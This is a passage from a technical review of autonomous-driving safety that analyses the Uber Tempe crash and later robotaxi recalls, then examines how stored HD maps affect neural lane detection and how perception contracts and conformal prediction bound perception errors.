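| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It predicted paths from an object's earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to drive along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

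Whenever the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it had to rely on the goal alone or assume that the object was standing still.

The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. In one passage NTSB links that failure to the missing crosswalk. Elsewhere it writes that the system could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign them the goal. So it is unclear whether the software was wrong about where pedestrians can be or only about how they move.

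Uber had reason to expect people there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely saw pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on this stretch of road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing.

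At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software found that the woman was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. This counted as an emergency because avoiding her required exceeding the system's limits, which were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and an increase in deceleration of 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second to check the hazard or give the operator time to take over. It would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

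### The assumption among the other causes

The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

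The Board lists three failures by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also lists the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

In a separate finding, the NTSB addresses the wrong assumption about pedestrians and criticises Uber for managing its software's limitations badly. The NTSB expects a system under development to make such errors, so it examines the safeguards that back the system up. Uber had removed two of these safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency brake during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and Volvo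 had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands.

### What could have changed the outcome

Uber later changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and let the braking force build up four times as fast. It then simulated the crash with a software version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before that moment, and avoided her. Uber tested all the changes together, so the result does not show which one mattered most.

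The following rough estimates are inferred from the timeline and are not findings of the Board. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking force built up so slowly under the old limits. If the force had also built up faster, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

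Under the old limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, 3.4 seconds after it first detected the woman. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had already walked from the turning lanes into the lane next to the car's. Software that kept a record of her positions could have projected her path into the car's lane, however it classified her. A longer record would probably have prevented the crash if the software had acted on it promptly.

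Assigning a small prior probability to crossing would also have required the software to keep each object's earlier positions. Suppose the software gives every object in the next lane a 1% probability of crossing, and each measurement of sideways movement is ten times as likely if the object really is crossing. Two independent measurements raise the probability to about 50%, and three raise it to 91%. But if the software discards the earlier positions each time it changes the object's class, it cannot measure sideways movement right after the change, and the probability returns to 1%. A planner with the 1,000-fold weighting used earlier would brake even at 1%, but it would also brake for every other object in the next lane.

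Volvo's simulations provide more direct evidence for an independent emergency brake. Volvo tested its standard system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The brake activated 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get out of its way. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

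The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo specified its pedestrian detection. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course. According to the NTSB, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

### Expected motion and visible motion

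Unlike the Uber software, which discarded evidence too soon, the software in the Cruise collision relied for too long on an assumption about something it could no longer detect. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections at first, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front. The software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

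Cruise traced the fault to a software release from January of that year and updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. It concluded that the same situation would no longer cause a collision, but did not explain how the new software treats the hidden section.

A more balanced use of the evidence might have prevented this crash. The two sections of a bus are joined, so if the rear slows down, the front has almost certainly slowed too. Suppose the software assigns a 10% probability to the hidden front braking, and the observed slowing of the rear is 50 times as likely if the front is braking as if it isn't. The probability of braking then rises to about 85%. A graphical model that links the two sections would make this update automatically, because evidence about either section changes the estimate for the other. But if the software fixes its estimate of the front's motion in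 advance, observations of the rear can't correct it.

Remembering the bus's moving front section for longer could have made this error worse, because a bus can brake within a second or two. An observation stays useful for longer when the situation is unlikely to change quickly, as when someone is lying next to a stopped car.

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that its vehicles could start moving when they no longer detected a person lying right beside them. In that situation, it would have been safer for the system to keep the person in memory for longer.

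An independent brake that reacted to the distance and closing speed of the nearest surface would not have needed any information about the front of the bus, and it would probably have reacted earlier than Cruise's software did. It is unclear whether it would have prevented the collision, because Cruise's report doesn't give the speeds or distances.

The Waymo collisions also involved an unusual combination of vehicles. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along a central turning lane. The pickup was at an angle and stuck out into the traffic lane on the right. A driverless Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty and nobody was injured.

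Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. It does not state what motion the software expected. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup was persistently out of line with the tow truck. The software may therefore have expected the pickup to swing back into line and leave the lane, but this is an inference.

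Waymo began to install new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It did not publish how the new software predicts the motion of towed vehicles.

Assigning a small prior probability to a vehicle continuing to move at an angle could have helped if the cars had enough time to observe the pickup. Suppose this prior is 1 in 10,000, and each second in which the pickup stays at an angle is 20 times as likely under this explanation as under normal towing. If the seconds count as independent evidence, the probability of this explanation reaches 44% after three seconds and 94% after four. The recall report does not include how long either car had the pickup in view, so it is unclear whether this would have been fast enough.

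An emergency brake might also have worked, since the cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup. But the pickup was only partly in their lane and touched the first car at its front left corner, so the brake would have needed to detect a partial overlap. A brake that used the same prediction of the pickup's path could have failed in the same way.

A system can also mispredict a common event. On 8 April 2025, a car moved slowly out of a driveway in Las Vegas towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue, slowed down and steered to the right. The car instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. No one was injured.

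Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the lane. The company's simulations and analysis showed that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Zoox first kept its driverless cars off faster roads, then updated the software on all 270 vehicles within nine days of the crash.

Drivers leaving a driveway often creep forward and then stop, so a model could have given this outcome enough probability to affect the robotaxi's plan without a special prior for rare events. A planner like that of Nyberg and colleagues, which follows the likely future but keeps a safe response ready for the worst one, might have avoided committing to a path that was safe only if the other car kept moving. A longer memory might not have helped, because the car's earlier movements also suggested that it would continue. The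 robotaxi was already slowing, and Zoox's report is not detailed enough to show whether an independent brake could have stopped it in time.

### The price of fewer false alarms

These expectations are also useful, because most vehicles in the next lane stay there and most buses that pull out of a stop keep going. Without such expectations, a car would brake whenever another road user could conceivably enter its path. Uber introduced its one-second pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

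Unexpected hard braking can increase the risk of a crash (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2025). In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days. Zoox reported that one vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it and that the other had wrongly predicted a collision. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation, and Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles the following year.

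A pause before braking can therefore prevent some collisions while making others worse. If only 1 in 1,000 emergency signals is real, and hard braking after a false signal causes a rear-end collision one time in 200, a car without the pause would have about five rear-end collisions for every real emergency. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how serious these collisions are and how often a pedestrian would die because the car braked one second later. At 44 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in that second.

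After Uber removed the pause, it reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The report is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the same software would have produced at 45 mph, the speed limit at the Tempe crash site.

Software can also cause a crash by wrongly treating an object as harmless. On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if the perception system gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. Such a score presumably helps a car avoid braking for things like plastic bags. The map should have been a second safeguard, but the score and the map both failed at this pole.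 Waymo changed both the software and the map.

Gentle, early braking is a compromise between ignoring a doubtful hazard and making an emergency stop. In Tempe, the software had already changed its classification of the object twice by 3.9 seconds before impact, a sign that it could not identify the object reliably. If the car had then begun to slow at only 2 m/s², it would have reached the point of impact about one second later and at about 23 mph. The woman might have been out of its path by then. These are again estimates from the recorded speeds and distances. If the object had been harmless, the car would have lost only a little time.

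Waymo has since adopted a similar response for roadworks. In April and May 2026, several of its driverless cars drove into construction zones on freeways. On one day, seven passed between the cones closing a lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists no collisions. It attributes the behaviour to a failure to recognise the zones, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. Among other changes, the new software slows the car as soon as it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

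## Using stored maps to correct lane detection

Many automated cars carry a high-definition (HD) map, which stores the positions of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings to within centimetres. The car can use this prior map to predict which lines to expect when rain, darkness or a lorry hides the paint. But roadworks often move lane markings, and a map made before the works then shows lines that no longer exist. Researchers can measure the map's effect on lane detection by removing it or damaging it in a known way, which is a more direct test than most other context cues allow.

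### Updating a mapped line

Suppose the map shows a lane marking, and 99% of such entries are correct. The odds that the marking exists are then 99 to 1. The camera takes a picture in which the detector finds no marking, and this is four times as likely if the marking has gone as if it is still there. Each such frame divides the odds by 4:

odds after n frames = 99 / 4ⁿ

Four independent frames reduce the odds to 99/256, a probability of about 28%. If 99.99% of map entries are correct, the odds start at 9,999 to 1. Six frames reduce the probability to 71%, and a seventh reduces it to 38%. A map with a hundredth as many errors therefore delays the correction by only three frames, or 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second.

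As in pedestrian detection, however, consecutive frames are not independent, and worn paint, standing water or low sun can hide a marking in all of them. Suppose something hides an existing marking for the car's whole approach in 5% of cases. Even an endless run of empty frames then favours absence by at most 20 to 1, because such a run occurs at least 5% of the time when the marking exists. With the 99% map, empty frames alone can't lower the probability of the marking below about 83%, whereas the formula for independent frames would put it under 0.01% after ten frames. To lower it further, the car needs a different kind of evidence, such as a new line painted a metre to the side.

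Map errors also tend to occur together. Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) point out in *M3TR* that real changes affect related lines in one place and leave most of the map correct. A new bicycle lane, for example, can make the stored lines for a whole road wrong. If a model assumes that each of five lines independently has a 1% chance of being gone, the chance that all five are gone is one in ten billion. But if repainting removes all five at once on 1% of roads, the actual chance is at least 1%. A graphical model can represent this with a single "road repainted" variable linked to every line, so that evidence against one line lowers the probability that the others are still there.

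### How the map enters a neural network

Most recent systems do not store a figure like 99%. They use a transformer, a neural network that starts with a fixed number of "queries". Each query is a list of numbers that the network refines, using the camera images, until it describes one line on the road. The designs differ in where the map enters. Immel and colleagues place stored lines in the queries, so that some queries start at the position of a mapped line. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, draw the map as an image and merge it with the features from the cameras. Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NavMapFusion*, use a step called cross-attention:

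softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q contains the queries, K and V contain two encodings of the map's lines, and d is the length of each encoding. The network calculates a score for each query paired with each map line. The softmax function turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the encodings in V. If there are only two map lines, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Training sets the parameters that produce Q, K and V along with those in the rest of the network.

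An engineer can print these weights, but they do not show how much the network depends on the map. A weight of 88% means that one map line contributes more than another, and both could be out of date. Peng and colleagues write that training, rather than a hand-set value, determines how their network weights the map against its other sources. The only practical way to measure this dependence is to change the map and see how the output changes. As with the motorway classifier, the network's dependence on the map reflects how reliable the map was in training.

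Monninger and colleagues put the map step before the camera step and justify this by Bayes' rule, in which the prior comes before the evidence. The change raised their score by 0.3 points, but the training does not ensure that the output is a true posterior probability.

### Taking the map away

In *D2HDMap*, Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) compared a full HD map with a lighter one that contains only drivelines, the paths that vehicles follow along each lane. Drivelines are not painted on the road, and they take less work to map and update than a full set of markings. They tested each network with its map and then without it.

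The table reports mean average precision (mAP). A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from a true line of the same type is below a threshold. The score is the average over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and over three types of line: lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings.

| Dataset | Map supplied | With the map | Map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Full HD map | 80.7 | 38.4 |
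| nuScenes | Full HD map and drivelines | 87.6 | 39.1 |
| nuScenes | Drivelines only | 44.8 | 37.8 |
| Argoverse 2 | Full HD map | 96.2 | 58.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | Full HD map and drivelines | 95.4 | 54.1 |
| Argoverse 2 | Drivelines only | 65.7 | 55.5 |

The paper's text and table give different figures for Argoverse 2. In the text, the driveline network scores 57.0 and loses only 1.6 points without its map, but the table shows a loss of 10.2 points. The paper does not explain the difference, though the driveline network has the smallest loss in both.

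Shon and colleagues attribute the large losses to shortcut learning. The full map contains the lines the network has to predict, so the network can copy them without learning to find them in the images. Immel and colleagues likewise note that such networks quickly learn to pass mapped lines through almost unchanged. The scores of 80.7 and 96.2 therefore largely measure copying from a perfect map. Immel and colleagues propose scoring only the lines not in the supplied map.

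When the map is removed, the driveline network's performance drops less than that of the network trained on the full HD map, mainly because its map helped it less. The network trained on the full HD map still performs slightly better without the map on both datasets.

How often the training examples include a map has a much larger effect. The full-map network in the table is the original Uni-PrevPredMap, which receives a map in only 20% of its training examples. It receives only its own earlier predictions in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 50%. Peng and colleagues compared this mixture with training in which every example included a map. The network trained with a map in every example scored 82.9 when tested with a map and 16.6 without one. The network trained on the mixture scored 80.9 and 74.0, which is two points lower with a map and 57 points higher without one.

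### Maps with missing lines

Software can easily detect that it has no map, but it is harder to detect that a map is missing some lines, because the incomplete map looks like a complete map of a simpler road.

Monninger and colleagues studied this problem with road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. These lines show where roads run but not where their lanes are. The coarse map raised the score on nuScenes from 22.4 to 27.2. These scores use looser thresholds and a larger area than those of Shon and colleagues, so the two sets are not comparable.

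The benefit of the map depended on distance. In an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide around the car, the average score was 35.6 with and without the map. In an area 120 metres long and 60 metres wide, the map raised the average from 11.8 to 18.0. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since a prior matters most where the sensor evidence is weak. But weak evidence also makes it harder for the cameras to correct an error in the map.

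To imitate incomplete maps, the group deleted road lines at random. When more than 70% of the lines were missing, the network trained on complete maps did worse than the version without a map. It had probably learned that a gap in the map means no road. The paper illustrates this with a night scene in which the network left out a side road that was missing from the map. However, the version without a map missed the same road, so the darkness may explain the error.

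Deleting map lines during training makes the network less sensitive to gaps in the map. Monninger and colleagues tried deletion rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A rate of 20% gave better results when the test map was complete, and 30% gave steadier results when much of it was missing. They considered 10% the best compromise over the whole range of map completeness.

A network that depends less on the map usually benefits less from a good one. When Peng and colleagues raised the share of training examples without any prior information from 30% to 70%, the score with a map fell from 82.7 to 78.0. But training on incomplete maps can also improve detection without a map. Immel and colleagues raised the score without a map by up to 1.4 points by hiding different parts of the map in different training examples.

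### Maps in the wrong place

A map can be complete and up to date but misaligned. If the car's estimate of its own position is wrong, every stored line appears in the wrong place. Shon and colleagues trained one version of their driveline network with random position errors and one without. The table shows each version's mAP on nuScenes.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Trained without errors | Trained with errors |
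|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 m | 39.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 m | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| 2 m | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| 2 m and 5° | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Without drivelines or position errors, the network scores 37.8. At a typical error of half a metre, the map loses most of its benefit, and at one metre both versions do worse than they would without it. The comparison somewhat understates the map's usefulness, because the same errors also displace the network's record of its earlier predictions.

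Errors in direction matter most at a distance. At 30 metres ahead, a 5° error moves a line sideways by about 2.6 metres, most of the width of a lane.

A good positioning system avoids the larger errors in this table. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) locates the car by matching the lines it detects with those on the map. On nuScenes its average error was 0.12 metres sideways and 0.59 metres along the road, and in the worst tenth of cases the error along the road exceeded 1.4 metres. On a straight road, an error in that direction barely affects the lane dividers, which look the same a metre further on, but it displaces pedestrian crossings.

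Small misalignments do less harm when the map is coarse. Monninger and colleagues normally aligned the OpenStreetMap lines by hand, and without that step the score fell only from 26.6 to 26.0. Loading the map of a different street is a more serious error, which might happen if the system reuses an old position.

| Training | Correct map | Map of another street |
|---|---|---|
| Correct maps only | 26.6 | 17.8 |
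| Wrong street in 10% of examples | 24.7 | 24.0 |

Without a map the score was 22.4, so the first network did much worse with the wrong map than with none. Training with some wrong maps nearly removed this effect but lowered the score by 1.9 points when the map was correct. This training raises the average score only if the car loads the map for the wrong street in more than about 23% of cases. An engineer who is mainly worried about those cases might accept the lower score with correct maps even if wrong maps are rare.

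### Outdated maps

Most of an outdated map is still correct, which makes the wrong part harder to notice. Peng and colleagues imitated outdated maps by moving individual lines up to 6 metres during training. They then tested the network with kinds of map damage it had not been trained on. The table gives the mAP on nuScenes.

| Map supplied | In training? | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No | 85.6 |
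| Single lines moved by up to 6 m | Yes | 80.9 |
| Up to 10 false lines added | No | 85.2 |
| Up to 10 lines deleted | No | 82.5 |
| Whole map moved by up to 3 m | No | 77.0 |
| Whole map moved by up to 9 m | No | 74.6 |
| Whole map rotated by up to 15° | No | 77.0 |
| None | Yes | 74.0 |

With every damaged map, the network did at least as well as with no map. False lines in the map did little harm, probably because the cameras could often show that nothing was there. Moving the whole map removed most of its benefit.

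This is good evidence that mixed training reduces dependence on the map, but the damage to the maps was artificial. Peng and colleagues say that no public dataset pairs recordings with maps that became outdated naturally, and they do not claim to have shown robustness on real roads. They tested maps mirrored left to right instead, and in the example they show, the output followed the real road. But they published no score for this test, and a mirrored map conflicts with the camera images almost everywhere. A real outdated map may be wrong about only one line and match the images elsewhere, which would make it look current.

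According to Immel and colleagues, earlier networks trained on artificial map changes did significantly worse on real ones. They suspect that artificial changes often don't match what the sensors show. Their method avoids this by hiding whole groups of related lines, such as every line of the car's own lane, but it assumes that the outdated parts of the map are already known.

### Detecting that the road has changed

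Du and colleagues find those parts by sorting lines into those on both the map and the road, those only on the map, and new ones only on the road. Their network usually gives a mapped line a low confidence score if the camera images do not support it, which marks the line as outdated.

Du and colleagues tested this on recordings of real changes, including added and removed pedestrian crossings. The network recognised 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged ones, compared with 40.0% and 68.2% for an earlier method. The two new figures average 57.4%, while guessing would give 50%. They call the performance robust, but these results do not justify that description.

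A single report of a change is weak evidence. The network reports a change in 48.9% of changed cases and 34.0% of unchanged ones, so such a report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. By Bayes' rule, if 1% of the crossings on a map have changed, one report of a change raises the probability of a change at a particular crossing from 1% to 1.4%. For a crossing that has changed, it would typically take about a hundred independent reports from passing cars, positive and negative, to raise the probability to 50%. Cars that use the same network would probably make the same mistakes, so even a hundred reports might not be enough.

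The sorting is still useful within the system. When the car ignored the lines marked as outdated, its average sideways position error in these recordings fell from 0.163 to 0.125 metres.

Du and colleagues also use an explicit probabilistic rule to update the stored map. The network estimates how uncertain each point on a line is, and a central computer combines the results of several drives. For one stored position x₀ and one new measurement x₁, with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the rule simplifies to

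new position = (x₀/σ₀² + x₁/σ₁²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²)

Suppose the stored position of a lane line has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and a car measures the line 0.6 metres to the left of that position. If the new measurement is equally precise, the stored line moves by 0.3 metres. If the measurement's standard deviation is 0.6 metres, the stored line moves by only 0.12 metres. An engineer can check every number in this calculation, but not the weighting inside the network.

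In a small test on 15 groups of overlapping recordings, the mAP on straight roads reached 57.6 on the third drive, compared with 50.7 when the computer ignored the uncertainties. But the rule works only if the line has stayed where it was. If a road crew has moved it by 0.6 metres, the average falls where there is no paint. The system therefore has to detect changes before it averages, and change detection is its weak part.

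According to *SceneEdited* (2025), a collection of altered city maps for testing, most methods locate a change but do not specify how to update the map. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) leaves the last step to a person. The researchers' golf cart collects predictions over many frames and compares them with the stored map in squares of 30 by 30 metres. A person then reviews the squares with poor agreement, because the error may be in the prediction rather than the map. At a construction site on their campus, traffic barriers made the predicted road edges unreliable.

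### Streets the network has already seen

A network can memorise a map from its training data even when nobody supplies one. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes dataset leakage, in which training includes information that the system would not normally have in use, usually making test scores too high. In mapping, the cause is often geographic overlap between training and test recordings. If both include the same junction, the network can recognise the buildings and recall where the lines are.

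*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap. In nuScenes, about 80% of the validation images and 85% of the test images were taken within 5 metres of a training image. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%. Dividing nuScenes into separate areas for training and testing lowered the score of MapTRv2, a widely used network that receives no map, from 72.7 to 26.2. The same change to Argoverse 2, which covers more ground, lowered the score from 65.3 to 55.2.

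Two further results suggest that such networks had memorised streets. MapTR, the predecessor of MapTRv2, predicted road edges that were not visible in the current camera images. When the group trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images of the same nuScenes streets, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 points on the separated one.

The same problem affects the tests of damaged maps. Peng and colleagues' network scored 74.0 without a map on the original division of nuScenes, while Shon and colleagues' version of it scored 38.4 on a division that separated the training and test areas. Peng and colleagues' network may have done well with damaged maps partly because it had memorized the correct one. It would not have this advantage in a new town, so the table's scores for outdated maps may overstate how well it would perform there.

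Even separate areas of one city share the same style of road. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that scored 48.8 on nuScenes, and it scored 14.8 on Argoverse 2 and 13.0 on their campus. The cameras also differed, so the unfamiliar roads explain only part of the drop. After more training on campus images, the network scored 56.9 there. But the group had split the images from four small areas at random, so leakage probably raised this score too.

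### Why mAP is not a safety limit

Even when mAP is high, a line can be any distance from its true position. Suppose one network places every line 1.2 metres to the side. All its lines fail at the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 metres and pass at 1.5 metres, so its mAP is about 33. A second network places a third of the lines perfectly and leaves out the rest, which also gives about 33. A car that follows the first network may drive over the edge of the road. With the second network, the planner can detect that lines are missing and slow down.

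An average score can also rise while the worst cases get worse. In the wrong-street test, the network trained on correct maps scored 26.6 with the right map, 17.8 with the wrong one and 22.4 with none. Based on these scores, a map that is wrong on nearly half of all roads would still raise the simple average, but on those roads the car would detect lanes worse than without a map.

None of these tests report an error bound for lane detection. Such a bound could be a limit on how often a lane edge is more than half a metre from its predicted position, on roads like those used to establish the limit.

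The results also differ between types of line. With its drivelines, the network of Shon and colleagues scored an average of 9.2 points more on the separated nuScenes areas than the best earlier network, MapDiffusion, which uses only cameras. For pedestrian crossings, however, it scored 22.4, compared with 32.9 for MapDiffusion.

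## Guaranteed limits on perception error, and how shift weakens them

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If its estimate of that distance were always within a metre of the truth, engineers could use standard control theory to prove that the two vehicles never collide. But when a neural network makes the estimate, the error has no guaranteed limit and depends on fog, rain and lighting in complicated ways. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how much error the car can tolerate and to measure how much the network makes.

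### A contract between perception and control

A perception contract lists, for each true state of the car and its surroundings, the outputs that the perception system may give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply this idea to a cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x)
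- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y in M(x)

Here x is the true state, e is the environment, such as fog density, and h(x, e) is the perception system's output. M(x) is the set of outputs allowed in state x. The controller g turns an output y into steering and braking, f gives the car's next state, and R is a set of safe states. Conformance means that the perception system's outputs stay within M(x). Correctness means that the controller's response to any output in M(x), however inaccurate, keeps the car in R. If both conditions hold for every state in R and every environment that the contract covers, a car that starts in R never leaves it.

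Engineers know the controller and the car's motion, so they can prove correctness by analysis. Conformance depends on a neural network, so in practice they test it on data. Experts also have to decide which environmental factors to include, and the contract does not cover the others.

Suppose a contract allows any output between 0.9 and 1.2 times the true distance. When a stationary car is 25 metres ahead, the output can be as high as 30 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 30 metres from 58 km/h. A controller that used the output as the true distance would allow this speed, and the car would hit the stationary one at about 28 km/h. The controller has to leave a larger margin to satisfy the correctness condition.

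### Reversing the contract on the road

A moving car has the output but not the true state, so it can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

This set, the preimage of y, contains every true state that could have produced the output. In the example, an output of 30 metres could come from any distance between 25 and 33 metres. The software picks the riskiest state in the preimage that also belongs to R, here 25 metres, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. This lowers the highest safe speed from 58 to 52 km/h.

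The proof that this keeps the car safe requires an ordering of states by risk, in which a response that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Distance to the vehicle ahead meets this requirement, because braking hard enough for a 25-metre gap is also hard enough for a 33-metre gap. Positions in the lane are harder to order this way. If the car could be either 0.8 metres left of the centre or 0.5 metres right of it, the left position is riskier, but steering sharply to the right could take a car in the other position out of its lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to meet this requirement.

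They also learned the preimage from data instead of deriving it from a written contract. They recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs in the CARLA simulator, across 20 kinds of weather, and used them to train a Bayesian neural network. The network's weights are random variables, so repeated runs on the same perception output give a range of possible states.

The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-sky scenarios. In the 45 with fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45.

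| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than it did with perfect perception, so it did not become safe simply by driving very slowly or stopping.

In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, Miao and colleagues found true states outside the learned preimage, which breaks the conformance condition. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof requires 100%, and they acknowledge that no method that learns the preimage from data can ensure this. The differences between steering methods also suggest that changing the controller can cause a distribution shift, even when the road and the weather stay the same. All three methods used the same learned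 preimage, but each takes the car through different states, some of which may have been rare in the training data.

### A limit from measured errors

Conformal prediction makes a weaker promise that engineers can keep with real data. It turns a single estimate into a set of values that contains the true one with a chosen probability, the coverage. The common "split" version sets aside some labelled cases that the network has not trained on. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the rule for n such calibration cases. To miss the true value with probability at most α, sort the calibration errors and take the one in position

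⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose engineers calibrate a distance estimator on 19 cases, and its three largest errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 3.8 metres. For 90% coverage, we use the 18th smallest error, since 20 × 0.9 = 18, which is 2.4 metres. If the estimator then gives a distance of 30 metres, the predicted range is 27.6 to 32.4 metres.

The proof assumes only that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than 2.4 metres. This holds however the network works and however its errors are distributed.

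With the same 19 cases, 99% coverage would require a 20th error, so the only valid range is infinite. For a miss rate of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 999 for 0.1% and almost a billion for one in a billion. Conformal prediction therefore still needs enormous test programmes to limit very rare errors.

### Coverage is an average over cases

Suppose 80% of the vehicles in the calibration data are within 50 metres, where the 2.4-metre limit covers 97.5% of errors. The other 20% are farther away, where it covers only 60%. The average is

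0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

as promised, but four in ten of the distant vehicles are outside the predicted range. A planner that reads "90%" as the reliability of each range will be too confident on fast roads, where distant vehicles matter most.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 19 cases, about one set in 12 gives a limit whose true coverage is below 80%, and the engineers can't tell from their set whether it is one of these. More calibration cases reduce this variation but do not make coverage equal at every distance.

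### Separate limits for separate states

Driving adds the problem that successive images are not exchangeable. A simple remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each time step of a drive and divide the permitted risk among the steps. For a 5% risk over 90 steps, the limit at each step may fail with a probability of only about 0.06%, which requires at least 1,799 recorded drives and usually gives very wide limits.

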